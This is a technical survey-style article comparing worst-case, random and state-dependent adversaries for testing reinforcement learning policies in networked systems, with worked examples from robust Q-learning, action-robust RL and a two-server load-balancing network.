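# Worst-case and random adversaries in testing reinforcement learning policies for networked systems

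## The two kinds of adversary and how a policy is scored against them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Researchers have trained policies for networked systems, which are systems of connected parts such as power grids, queueing networks, communication networks and teams of robots. Parts of a network can fail, or an attacker can take them over, while the rest keep working. To test a trained policy under these conditions, researchers let an adversary control some of the nodes (individually controllable parts, such as servers, relays, substations or robots) and measure how much worse the system performs.

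A policy's score depends on how the adversary gets its nodes. An adversary is often called "worst-case" if it holds the same well-chosen group of nodes throughout, and "random" if it gets new nodes at random at every step. Neither label is reliable. An adversary that observes the system and then picks new nodes at every step can do at least as much damage as either of them. Two tests can also rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

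### A network as a decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reward Machines* (2020) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. At step t the system is in state sₜ, and the controller takes action aₜ and receives reward rₜ. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ, so earlier events matter only if the state records them. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state.

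The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return G is the sum of the rewards when γ = 1, and a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. Because the transitions are random, and often the policy is too, a policy is scored by its expected return, E[G].

In a networked system, both the state and the action have one part per node. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) writes the joint action of N nodes as a = (a₁, …, a_N) and the joint state in the same way. The next state of node i depends only on the current states and actions of i and its immediate neighbours, so the transition probability of the whole network is a product of N local ones. Each node earns a local reward, and the objective is the sum of these rewards across nodes,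 discounted over time. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) instead averages the local rewards and lets a node's next state depend on its own action and its neighbours' states, but not on their actions.

If a node's action directly affects its neighbours' next states, an attacker who captures the node can disturb them at the next step. If only the node's state affects them, the attacker must first degrade that state, and the harm reaches the neighbours one step later. In both models the harm then spreads outward through successive neighbourhoods, so a node's own reward is a poor guide to how much damage its capture would do.

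One central controller may choose the whole joint action, or each node may run a local policy based only on that node's surroundings. In either case, an adversary that captures node i replaces that node's action, aᵢ. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) notes that the global state and action spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, twenty nodes with two actions each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint actions.

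The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many training methods estimate it because a controller that knows the best possible Q-function can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value. An adversary can use the same function to take the action with the lowest value. This attack is sensible but not always the most damaging, because the victim's Q-function measures the effect of a single disruption, after which the normal policy resumes. An adversary that will still control the node at the next step may do more damage with an action that seems mild at first but sets up a collapse later. To find such actions, it needs its own Q-function that accounts for its future attacks.

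### Which nodes, at which steps, doing what

Three choices define an adversary: the nodes it captures, the steps at which it acts, and what the captured nodes then do. Papers that describe an adversary as "random" often randomize one of these choices without specifying how the others are made.

*Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) gives the clearest definitions of how an adversary chooses nodes. Every adversary has the same attack budget k, the number of nodes it may influence at one time, and only the way it picks them varies. A fixed-set adversary ("fixed intelligent" in the paper) commits permanently to one set of k nodes. A state-dependent adversary ("mobile intelligent") chooses its set as a function of the current state. A random adversary ("uniformly random") gets a new set at each step, drawn uniformly from all sets of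 size k and independently of earlier draws. A random adversary needs to know only the number of nodes. A fixed-set adversary needs to know the network, and a state-dependent one must also see what every node is currently doing.

A random fixed set is drawn once, before the episode, and stays the same until the end. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, ARTS, that repeatedly picks random groups of agents to act as attackers. If each group keeps its role for a whole episode, ARTS tests a policy against random fixed sets, and its results are weak evidence of how the policy would perform against an adversary that moves at every step.

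Adversaries also differ in when they attack. Some act at every step, while others act at each step with an attack probability δ. An adversary can therefore have a fixed target but attack at random times, and some papers call such an adversary random as well.

Captured nodes may go silent, act at random or take the most harmful actions available. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four things that an attacker can alter: the true state of the system, the observation that the victim receives, the action it takes and the reward it gets. They limit each to a set of feasible manipulations, since some are physically impossible and others would reveal the attacker. In this scheme, node capture is an attack on actions, in which the altered joint action may differ from the intended one in at most k parts. In the model of Li and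 colleagues, a captured agent follows the adversary's policy with weight ε and its own with weight 1 − ε, so ε = 1 means full control. The adversary of Brown and colleagues is milder. It poses as a neighbour and makes one of the node's options look more rewarding, but never controls the node directly. How an adversary gets its targets doesn't determine what it does with them, so a random adversary can strike nodes at random and then make them act as harmfully as possible.

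The comparison of random with chosen nodes goes back to network science. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from model networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, either at random or starting with those that had the most links. They then measured the diameter, defined as the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In a scale-free network, where most nodes have few links and a handful have very many, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the diameter unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random also had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the diameter. The gap came from the uneven distribution of links, since the choice of nodes made no substantial difference in networks where all nodes had roughly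 the same number of links.

This result does not always carry over to trained policies. In these experiments a removed node stays removed, so what Albert and colleagues call random failure is the loss of a random fixed set of nodes, and nothing in their networks reacts to that loss. A trained policy does react, and the adversary may move between nodes, so random choices can hurt more than deliberate ones.

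### The three scores

Take a victim policy π (the trained policy under test, which does not change during the test) and a budget k. Let α stand for the adversary's policy, which tells the captured nodes what to do given the state and the set of nodes it currently holds, and let Kₜ be the set it holds at step t. The three scores are

F(k) = min over K of [ min over α of E[G] ], where Kₜ = K at every step;

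R(k) = min over α of E[G], where each Kₜ is a fresh random draw;

S(k) = min over κ of [ min over α of E[G] ], where Kₜ = κ(sₜ).

In F, the fixed-set score, K ranges over all sets of k nodes. Li and colleagues define their attack by the same double minimum, with the set chosen at the start of the episode and held to the end. They also prove that a most harmful adversary exists, because there are finitely many sets and fixing any one of them leaves a control problem that has a solution. In R, the random score, the expectation includes an average over the draws, so the result doesn't depend on a single unlucky set. In S, the state-dependent score, κ assigns a set of k nodes to every state. A low score means heavy damage. Both F and S are worst-case returns, but over different classes of adversaries, so the term "worst case" is ambiguous unless the class is specified.

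S(k) is never above F(k), because the minimum over all rules κ includes the rules that give the same set in every state, and these are the fixed-set adversaries. Brown and colleagues make the same observation about their mobile adversary.

S(k) is never above R(k) either. With one step remaining, each possible set, together with the most harmful actions on it, leads to some expected reward. The random adversary gets the average of these rewards and the state-dependent adversary gets the lowest, which cannot exceed the average. The same comparison holds one step earlier, because the future under the state-dependent adversary is already no better for the system, and the argument repeats back to the first step. McMahan and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Against a fixed victim policy, some optimal attack is deterministic and depends only on the current state, where the state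 includes what has already happened within the step, so choosing targets at random can at most match the best state-dependent rule.

The argument holds only if the two adversaries have the same power over actions and the state-dependent one sees the full state, including anything the victim policy remembers. If a paper gives its random adversary full control of each node but lets its state-dependent adversary only jam, the order can fail because of that difference in power, regardless of how either adversary picks its targets.

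The score against random fixed sets is never below F(k), because it averages the values that the best adversary on each set achieves, and F(k) is the lowest of those values. There is no such ordering between F(k) and R(k).

### Why fixed and random have no fixed order

Two invented examples are enough to prove it. Both are illustrations, with two nodes and a budget of k = 1.

In the first case, a node fails after three attacks in a row, and the return is 1 if both nodes still work after step 3 and 0 otherwise. A fixed-set adversary attacks the same node three times, which always causes a failure at step 3, so F = 0. A random adversary produces one of eight equally likely sequences of targets, and two of these hit the same node three times. The chance of a failure is therefore 1/4, so R = 3/4. The state-dependent adversary can use the same attacks as the fixed-set adversary, so S = 0.

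This system would look fairly safe against random attack in a short test but not in a long one. Over ten steps, the random adversary has about an 83% chance of producing a run of three, and on average the first such run ends at step 7.

In the second example, a controller sends 100 packets, one per step, through one of two relays, and an attacked relay loses any packet sent through it. The controller sends the first packet through a default relay and each later packet through the relay that was not under attack at the previous step. The return is the number of packets that arrive.

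A fixed-set adversary can destroy at most one packet. If it attacks the default relay, the first packet is lost, and the controller then switches to the other relay and stays there, so F = 99. A random adversary attacks the relay in use half the time, whatever the controller does, so it destroys 50 packets on average and R = 50. A state-dependent adversary that knows the controller's rule can predict each switch and always attack the relay the controller will use next, so all 100 packets are lost and S = 0.

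So F is below R in one system and above it in the other. A fixed adversary does better when damage builds up under sustained pressure, but a controller that learns from the last attack is more vulnerable to an adversary that moves, even blindly. Brown and colleagues prove that a random adversary with few nodes can also outdo a fixed one in a less artificial setting, a ring of learning agents.

The relay example also shows that the choice of test can change which controller a tester recommends. Suppose a second controller tosses a fair coin for every packet instead of following the rule above. Against a fixed-set adversary, the coin-tosser delivers 50 packets on average and the rule-follower delivers 99. Against a random adversary, both deliver 50 on average. Against a state-dependent adversary that must commit to a relay before the coin lands, the coin-tosser still averages 50, but the rule-follower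 delivers none. A tester who tried only fixed sets would therefore recommend the rule-follower, despite its complete failure against a state-dependent adversary. The order of moves within a step also matters. The attacker of McMahan and colleagues sees the victim's chosen action before altering it, and an adversary with that advantage would destroy all 100 packets of either controller.

### An attack gives an upper bound

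Computing any of the three scores requires searching for a minimum over adversary policies, which is possible because the victim policy does not change. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) starts from a two-player game between a victim and an adversary. Once the victim's policy is frozen, its choices become part of the environment's randomness, and the game reduces to an ordinary MDP with the adversary as the only decision-maker. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves the corresponding result for teams, that an attacker can treat victims with a fixed joint policy as part of the environment. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then train the adversary. Gleave and colleagues argue that assuming a frozen policy is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

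But training may not find the attack that minimizes the return. The worst attack in a class does at least as much damage as any other, so the return measured under any one attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error over a finite number of episodes. A policy may therefore do well in the test only because the attack was weak.

The robot games of Gleave and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. In one game, a simulated humanoid tries to run past a blocker. Against one of the victims, an ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes, and a blocker that took random actions won less than 1%. An adversary trained against this victim won 86% without ever standing up, after less than 3% of the training steps that the victim had received. A tester who used only the random blocker would have called the runner nearly unbeatable. ("Random" has another meaning here: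 the blocker's actions are random, but the attacker is always the same.) A trained adversary can also miss weaknesses that other opponents exploit. In a sumo game, trained adversaries won 62% and 45% of episodes against two of the victims, which was less than ordinary opponents from the existing pool achieved.

A guarantee requires a lower bound on the worst-case total reward. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes constructing this bound as the role of certification in robust reinforcement learning. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) develops such bounds for objectives that account for risk. It assumes an adversary that can distort the state the policy observes, within a set limit, rather than one that controls nodes. A certificate and an attack give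 lower and upper bounds on the same worst-case total reward only if they assume the same adversary.

For a fixed-set adversary, the tester must also find the worst set of nodes to attack. There are N!/(k!(N−k)!) sets of k nodes out of N, or 1,140 for N = 20 and k = 3. Each set is a separate decision problem, so at one hour of training per set, an exhaustive test would take almost seven weeks. Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of sets grows. Li and colleagues report that the number increases by a factor of 10¹³⁹ between a ten-agent system and one where 100 agents are chosen out of 1,000, and they prove that finding the worst set is NP-hard.

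Sampling sets at random is a poor substitute if few of them are dangerous. Suppose that only one of the 1,140 sets brings the system down. A tester who tries 100 different sets at random has about a 9% chance of including it. The random adversary has a similar weakness. If one of the system's 20 nodes is critical, an adversary that draws three nodes at each step holds that node 15% of the time and has about a 0.3% chance of holding it for three given steps in a row.

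In a small system, the state-dependent adversary can be easier to compute than the fixed-set adversary, even though it is stronger. Computing it means solving a single decision problem in which each step's action includes the choice of nodes. With 20 nodes, k = 3 and two actions per node, that problem has 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 options in each state. The fixed-set adversary must keep the same nodes throughout, so computing it means solving a separate problem for each of the 1,140 possible sets. The state-dependent adversary's advantage shrinks in large networks because the number of states also grows very large.

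These scores can be compared only when the budgets match. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) considers adversaries that may shift a model's transition probabilities by up to a set amount, and states that a system robust against one budget is robust against every smaller one. The same holds for captured nodes if the adversary may let a node behave normally, because a larger budget then includes every attack that a smaller one allows. So if a random adversary with one node does less harm than a fixed-set adversary with three, the difference cannot be attributed to randomness. The targets must also be of the same kind. Removing a node disables all of its links, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* points out, so k nodes are a bigger budget than k links.

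The attack probability δ is the easiest part of the budget to overlook. In an episode of 200 steps, a fixed-set adversary that holds three nodes throughout has 600 opportunities to issue a harmful action. A random adversary with the same k and δ = 0.25 has 150 on average. If the system does better against the random adversary, the reason may be that it had fewer opportunities to attack, rather than that its targets moved. A fair comparison gives both adversaries the same k, the same δ and the same power over the nodes they hold, and varies only how they choose those nodes.

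## Random takeover of a controller: the cliff and puddle experiments

In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019), Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues studied an adversary that seizes control at random moments and then takes the most harmful action available. They were motivated by power grids, transport systems and communication networks, where they argue that an attack on a few nodes can have knock-on effects that destabilise the whole system. Such attacks are rare, so they wanted a controller that could prepare for them without experiencing one in training. They ran their experiments in small grid worlds rather than networks.

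### The learning target

Q-learning, the standard method that they modify, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it moves the entry for the latest action part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the estimated return from s′ onwards. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the controller itself will pick the best next action, so V(s′) is the highest value of Q(s′, a) over all actions a.

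Suppose instead that an adversary takes over at each step with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ the controller acts and the system gets the highest value in the table for that state. With probability δ the adversary acts and the system gets the lowest. The expected value is therefore

V(s′) = (1 − δ) · max Q(s′, a) + δ · min Q(s′, a)

The rest of the method stays the same, and setting δ = 0 gives back ordinary Q-learning.

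In an invented example, a walker can go along the edge of a cliff or take a detour. At the edge, the best action is worth −10 and the worst, stepping off the cliff, is worth −113. On the detour, the best is worth −12 and the worst −14. Ordinary Q-learning selects the edge. With δ = 0.1, the edge is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−113) = −20.3 and the detour −12.2. If these four estimates stay fixed, the detour is better once δ exceeds about 2%.

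In actual training, the estimates also fall as δ rises, because each one accounts for attacks that may come later. The action with the lowest value in this table is therefore the most harmful one an adversary can choose if it may regain control at any later step, which is not true of the lowest value in an ordinary Q-function.

The worst-case action is one of several kinds of takeover the method can model. In its general form, Klima and colleagues list the policies that might be in control, give each a probability that can depend on the state, and average over them. For example, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random can represent a breakdown.

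### Two agents, one of them captured

When two agents act together, the table needs an entry for every pair of actions (a₁, a₂). Klima and colleagues assume that the adversary captures at most one agent per step, each with probability δ/2:

V(s′) = (1 − δ) · max over a₁ and a₂ of Q
  + (δ/2) · min over a₁ of [ max over a₂ of Q ]
  + (δ/2) · min over a₂ of [ max over a₁ of Q ]

This is a random adversary with budget k = 1 that attacks with probability δ. It doesn't look for the weaker agent.

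Read literally, the second term has the adversary set a₁ first, and agent 2, the healthy agent, sees that action before choosing its best reply. A footnote in the paper describes the opposite order, in which an all-knowing attacker moves last. That order would require the maximum outside and the minimum inside. The order can matter a great deal. For example, if two agents earn 1 for choosing the same of two actions and 0 otherwise, the healthy agent is guaranteed 1 when it moves second but only 0 when it must commit first.

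An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Learning robust policies when losing control*, uses a harsher formula, in which the healthy agent keeps to its half of the best joint action while the attacker chooses the worst action against it. This seems closer to a real network, where nodes act at the same time and a healthy node would detect a takeover one step later at the earliest.

### Learning about attacks without seeing any

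The adversary chooses from the controller's own actions, and Q-learning tries bad actions as it explores, so the table already contains the consequences of an attack. Once the walker has stepped off the cliff by accident, the table includes the penalty for that step, which is the same if an adversary forces it. The table lacks only the frequency of attacks, which δ specifies. The method would fail if the attacker could take actions that the controller can't, or in states that exploration never reaches.

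The learning converges because taking a maximum or a minimum cannot enlarge the difference between two Q-tables. If the tables' corresponding entries differ by at most 10, then in any state their highest entries differ by at most 10, and so do their lowest. The weighted averages of the highest and lowest entries therefore also differ by at most 10. Multiplying by a discount factor of γ = 0.9 reduces the gap to at most 9. Repeated updates shrink it towards zero, so every starting table leads to the same final values. The nested maxima and minima in the two-agent formula cannot enlarge a difference either.

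In practice, each update uses one noisy sample. To handle this, Klima and colleagues use a theorem by Szepesvári and Littman that requires bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. They prove that the method converges for any fixed δ, and that it converges to the ordinary optimal Q-function if δ falls to zero during training. Neither result strictly covers their experiments, which use γ = 1 and constant learning rates.

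### The cliff and the puddles

The cliff experiment uses a textbook problem on a grid of 4 × 12 cells. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the cliff fills the cells between them. Each move has a penalty of 1, except that a step into the cliff has a penalty of 100 and returns the walker to the start.

In the puddle world, two agents steer one robot from the top left corner of a 6 × 6 grid to the bottom right. One agent can move the robot up or down, or leave it in place. The other can move it one cell left, one or two cells right, or leave it in place. The costs are the same as in the cliff experiment, with puddles replacing the cliff as the hazard.

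Klima and colleagues compared their version of Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning and two related methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA. Q-learning estimates the return from acting perfectly after the current step, whereas the other two estimate the return from the policy in use, including its exploratory moves. All the methods explored by moving at random 10% of the time, so SARSA and Expected SARSA learned some caution from their own mistakes and were harder to beat than ordinary Q-learning. Klima and colleagues also made a robust version of Expected SARSA by adding the same δ · min term.

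In the first set of tests, the methods trained with no disturbances, with random actions 10% of the time, or with attacks 10% of the time. Over the first 100 episodes, the robust methods did better than the others, most clearly under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they still did better than Q-learning and SARSA, but the paper reports only that they did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

The second set of experiments is closer to a test of a finished policy. Each method trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then ran for 50,000 with them. The attack probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.2 per step, and the robust methods were given the correct value. On the cliff, the robust methods did about as well as SARSA or Expected SARSA over parts of that range. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe routes. In the puddle world, robust Q-learning had the best average return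 at every attack probability.

It achieved this by keeping further from the puddles. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of length 6 close to them. With δ = 0.01 the path was just as long but further away, and with δ = 0.1 its length rose to 8. The workshop paper used a larger grid of 10 × 10 cells, where entering a puddle carried a penalty of 1,000 and ended the episode. The path length rose from 10 at δ = 0 to 13 at δ = 0.01, 15 at δ = 0.1 and 16 at δ = 0.3.

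A higher return did not always mean fewer accidents. In the larger grid, at an attack probability of 0.001, the robust Q-learning agent stepped into puddles more often than agents trained with some of the other methods, but it had a better return because it avoided needlessly long detours. An operator who mainly wants to prevent a collapse would need to penalize it more heavily or set a separate limit on how often it may happen.

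### When the assumed attack probability is wrong

To see how much the robust methods depend on knowing δ, Klima and colleagues trained them with δ = 0.1 and tested them at actual attack probabilities from 0.025 to 0.2. The robust methods still beat the others in most cases. They were clearly ahead in the puddle world but roughly level with SARSA on the cliff, where SARSA's results varied widely between runs.

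On the larger grid in the workshop paper, performance depended more on the choice of δ. Robust Q-learning trained with δ = 0.01 was the best method only up to an actual attack probability of 0.05. Trained with δ = 0.1, it was best at 0.1 and 0.2, but not when attacks were rarer, because it took detours that it seldom needed.

In the invented cliff example, underestimating δ loses more than overestimating it. A walker who assumes δ = 0.1 when there are no attacks loses 2 by taking the detour, while one who assumes no attacks when δ is 0.1 loses about 8. As with the attack budget k, a worst-case return for a high δ also holds for any lower δ, so an overestimate is safe, though it can reduce the return. If δ is underestimated, the worst-case return may not hold.

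An operator might estimate δ for mechanical failures from maintenance records. But an attacker chooses how often to attack, and past frequency is a poor guide to what the attacker will do after finding a weakness. Reporting a policy's return over a range of δ would be more informative than reporting it at a single estimated value.

### The same adversary in robot control

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed almost the same adversary independently of any network. They mix the agent's policy π with an adversary's policy π̄:

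π_mix(a | s) = (1 − δ) · π(a | s) + δ · π̄(a | s)

Drawing an action from this mixture is the same as tossing a coin to decide whether the controller or the adversary acts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive the same (1 − δ) · max + δ · min equation from the mixture in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*.

Tessler and colleagues prove that some optimal policy in this model is deterministic, and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits to a policy first. This is because only one of them acts at a time. The agent's action has no effect when the adversary is in control, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. In their second model, the system always executes a blend of the two actions, (1 − δ)a + δā, and the agent may need to randomize. A team with one captured agent resembles the second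 model because the healthy agents' actions still affect the system during the attack, so the result for a single controller may not carry over to a network.

Tessler and colleagues used simulated robots and neural networks in their experiments, and trained the adversary alongside the agent. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the takeover model worked best with δ between 0.1 and 0.15. With δ = 0.1, it beat the ordinary training method on most of the robots, even without disturbances. It did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole. They suggest, as one explanation, that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all. The tests used random disturbances and altered body masses, so they don't measure the worst-case return.

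A result from Tessler and colleagues qualifies the claim that a controller can prepare for attacks without seeing them. When they kept the robust update but collected the training data without the adversary's interference, the takeover model lost its advantage. Exploration soon reaches every dangerous state in a grid of 36 cells, but a robot has far too many states for that, and the adversary may be needed to bring the agent into the dangerous ones.

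Liu and colleagues add a guarantee with an algorithm that keeps a high and a low estimate of the return. With high probability, the low estimate is a true lower bound for the policy the algorithm outputs. This guarantee applies only to an adversary that acts with the assumed probability. They trained policies with δ = 0.2 on the cliff and on a pole-balancing task. When random or fixed harmful actions disturbed these policies, they earned much more overall than those from a non-robust method.

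### What random timing leaves out

A test weaker than this one can still be called an attack. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an "action attack" replaces each agent's action with a random valid one, with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The paper's method stayed ahead of a standard one at the two lower rates, but at 0.4 their scores on familiar tasks were almost equal (0.301 and 0.294). At the edge of a cliff, where one move in four is fatal, replacing 40% of moves with random ones sends the walker over only as often as a worst-case takeover with δ = 0.1.

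Even when it uses the most harmful actions, the adversary of Klima and colleagues can't choose when to take control. Suppose the robot's path includes one cell where a particular agent could send it into a puddle. With δ = 0.1 and two agents, the adversary captures that agent at that step 5% of the time. The expected loss is a little over 5, so a robust learner would rightly accept the risk if the only detour took 10 extra moves. An attacker limited to one takeover per episode, but free to time it, would succeed every time. The workshop paper leaves strategic timing to future work. The general formula allows δ to vary with the state, but someone would still have to specify which states an attacker would choose.

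Random timing also makes long attacks rare. At δ = 0.1, the adversary has only a 1% chance of controlling one of the two agents in both of two given consecutive steps. A fixed-set adversary that held the vertical agent throughout could keep the robot in the top row and away from the goal forever. No policy for the other agent could prevent this, so the puddle world can't show which policies perform better under permanent capture.

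Recent work has mostly kept the harmful action and changed the timing or reach of the attack. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) still uses both models of Tessler and colleagues as benchmarks for drone control, and *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) restates the takeover model for the same problem. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces random takeover with an adversary that can alter every action by a limited amount, and trains against it.

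Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the mixture to test teams of agents, including controllers of traffic signals and of voltage in power networks. They gave the disturbing policy, which was random, greedily harmful or trained to do damage, a weight of 0.1 on all agents or 0.2 on one agent. Across their experiments, robustness to disturbances of the whole team poorly predicted robustness to disturbances of one agent. A single δ applied across a network could therefore miss the case that worried Klima and colleagues, in which a few nodes bring down the rest.

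Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, removed δ. In their model, an unknown but fixed group of agents can overwrite its own part of the joint action at every step, and the learner sees only the planned actions, the rewards and the states. They constructed two systems that produce identical data under a mild attack but have different worst cases. No learner can tell the two apart from that data, so good results against the attacks that occurred can't certify the worst-case return. The learner of Klima and colleagues avoids this problem because it knows which action it has executed and can learn what each one does. An operator who sees the commands sent to a compromised substation, but not what the substation did, lacks this information.

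## Choosing the weakest node: a two-node load-balancing network

The adversary in the cliff and puddle experiments captures either agent with equal probability, even if one of them could do far more harm. In *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021), the adversary instead uses the current state to choose the node and action that would do the most damage. The test system is a network of two connected servers that fail if their queues overflow.

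### From minimax-Q to RoM-Q

Their algorithm, RoM-Q (robust multi-agent Q-learning), extends minimax-Q, which Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed for two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The table in minimax-Q has an entry Q(s, a, o) for every state s, every action a of the learner and every action o of the opponent. Ordinary Q-learning would value a state by its highest entry, which is too optimistic when someone else chooses o. Minimax-Q uses the highest return that the learner can guarantee:

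V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σₐ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) ]

Here π gives the probability of each of the learner's actions. Randomizing can help because both players move at once. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who anticipates a fixed choice can beat it, but playing each option a third of the time guarantees an even result on average.

A linear program finds these probabilities and the largest expected return v that they guarantee. For each opponent action, one constraint requires the learner's expected return against that action to be at least v. Minimax-Q solves one such program per training step and uses the resulting v as V(s′) in the usual learning target, r + γV(s′).

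Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple soccer game by freezing each trained policy and then training a challenger to beat it. Two policies trained by ordinary Q-learning won over 99% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but none against their challengers. Two minimax-Q policies did equally well against the random opponent and won 35% and 37.5% of games against their challengers. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he couldn't prove at the time that minimax-Q converges, and that he and Szepesvári later found conditions under which it does.

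Minimax-Q has to know in advance which player is the opponent. In a network, that means knowing which nodes the attacker will capture. RoM-Q needs only their number, k. At each training step it goes through every possible set K of k nodes, treats that set as the opponent and the healthy nodes as a single player, and solves the linear program for the healthy nodes. It then learns from the set with the lowest value:

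V(s) = min over K of V_K(s)

where V_K(s) is the minimax-Q value when the adversary holds K. With two nodes and k = 1, this takes two linear programs per step. The number of sets grows so quickly with the size of the network that Nisioti and colleagues suggest sampling them in larger systems.

In Nisioti and colleagues' equation for V(s), the captured nodes act first and the healthy ones reply, but in their algorithm, RoM-Q, the healthy nodes first commit to probabilities. In the previous section's example, where two agents are rewarded for matching actions, an agent is guaranteed 1 if it replies, 1/2 if it commits to a coin toss, and 0 if it commits to a fixed action. RoM-Q would learn from the 1/2, but Nisioti and colleagues tested a deterministic policy, which can guarantee less than the value in the learning target.

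As in the earlier method, no attacker takes part in training. The controller takes a random joint action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q. The learning target includes the value of the next state under attack, so the action with the highest Q is the best one if every node obeys now and an adversary attacks at every later step. This makes the controller avoid states in which a captured node could do serious harm, even when the immediate penalty for being in them is small.

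Nisioti and colleagues do not prove convergence, but the contraction argument from the previous section also applies here. Neither solving the linear programs nor taking the lowest of their values can increase the difference between two Q-tables.

### One state, worked through

Suppose that in some state each node can either execute a task or stay idle, and that the Q-table contains these invented values:

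| | Node 2 executes | Node 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 executes | 10 | 8 |
| Node 1 idles | 4 | 0 |

Without an attack, both nodes execute and the state is worth 10. An adversary that captures node 1 does the most damage by idling it. Node 2's best reply is to execute, which gives 4. An adversary that captures node 2 also idles it, and node 1's best reply gives 8. Executing is always the better choice for a healthy node in this state, so randomizing gains nothing and the linear programs return the same two values. RoM-Q learns from the lower value, 4.

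If an attack is certain and a fair coin decides which node it hits, the state has value (4 + 8)/2 = 6. If the attack happens with probability δ = 0.2 and the coin still picks the node, the value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The random-takeover formula of Klima and colleagues gives the same result for this table.

RoM-Q's target of 4 is therefore lower than 9.2 for two reasons. Assuming that an attack is certain lowers the value from 9.2 to 6, and choosing the node lowers it from 6 to 4. An adversary that always picks node 1 but attacks only 20% of the time leaves 8.8, which is 0.4 less than one that picks a node at random and attacks at the same rate. If RoM-Q did better than the earlier method in a test, its assumption of constant attack could explain the gain as easily as its choice of node. Nisioti and colleagues compared RoM-Q only with Q-learning and minimax-Q.

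### The attack used in testing

The test uses a separate procedure, which can attack any policy that comes with a Q-table. For each state, it goes through every set of k nodes and every action those nodes could take. It assumes that the healthy nodes make their best reply, and records the set and actions that leave the lowest value:

attack(s) = the K and a_K that minimize [ max over a₋K of Q(s, a_K, a₋K) ]

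where a_K stands for the actions of the captured nodes and a₋K for those of the healthy ones. The result is a lookup table that names a target and an action for every state. At each step of the test, the adversary arrives with probability δ and follows this table. Otherwise, both nodes act normally.

During training, RoM-Q assumes an attack at every future step and never uses δ. The test varies δ to measure how the trained policy performs under conditions ranging from no attacks to constant attacks.

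Nisioti and colleagues built an attack table from the Q-values of each of three trained policies and ran every table against every policy. Testing all the combinations matters because an attack fitted to one policy may miss the weaknesses of another, and doing well only against its own attack is little evidence that a policy is robust.

### Two queues near overflow

Each of the two nodes can hold up to three tasks, and at every step a new task arrives at each node with probability 0.5. A node can execute a task, offload one to the other node, do both or do neither. The network has 16 combinations of loads and 16 joint actions, so its Q-table is very small.

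Each node adds 8 to the reward per step as long as it has not overflowed. An overflow subtracts 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 50 steps. Off-loading a task subtracts 2. Executing one subtracts 4 at node 1 but only 1 at node 2, so sending a task from node 1 to node 2 and executing it there subtracts 3 in total, less than executing it at node 1. Under ideal conditions, the average deduction is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 per step. That leaves 14 of the possible 16, or 700 per episode, which is the optimum that Nisioti and colleagues give.

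The lowest-cost plan is fragile. If node 2 does all the work, it receives an average of one task per step, which is the most it can execute, so it has no spare capacity when several tasks arrive together.
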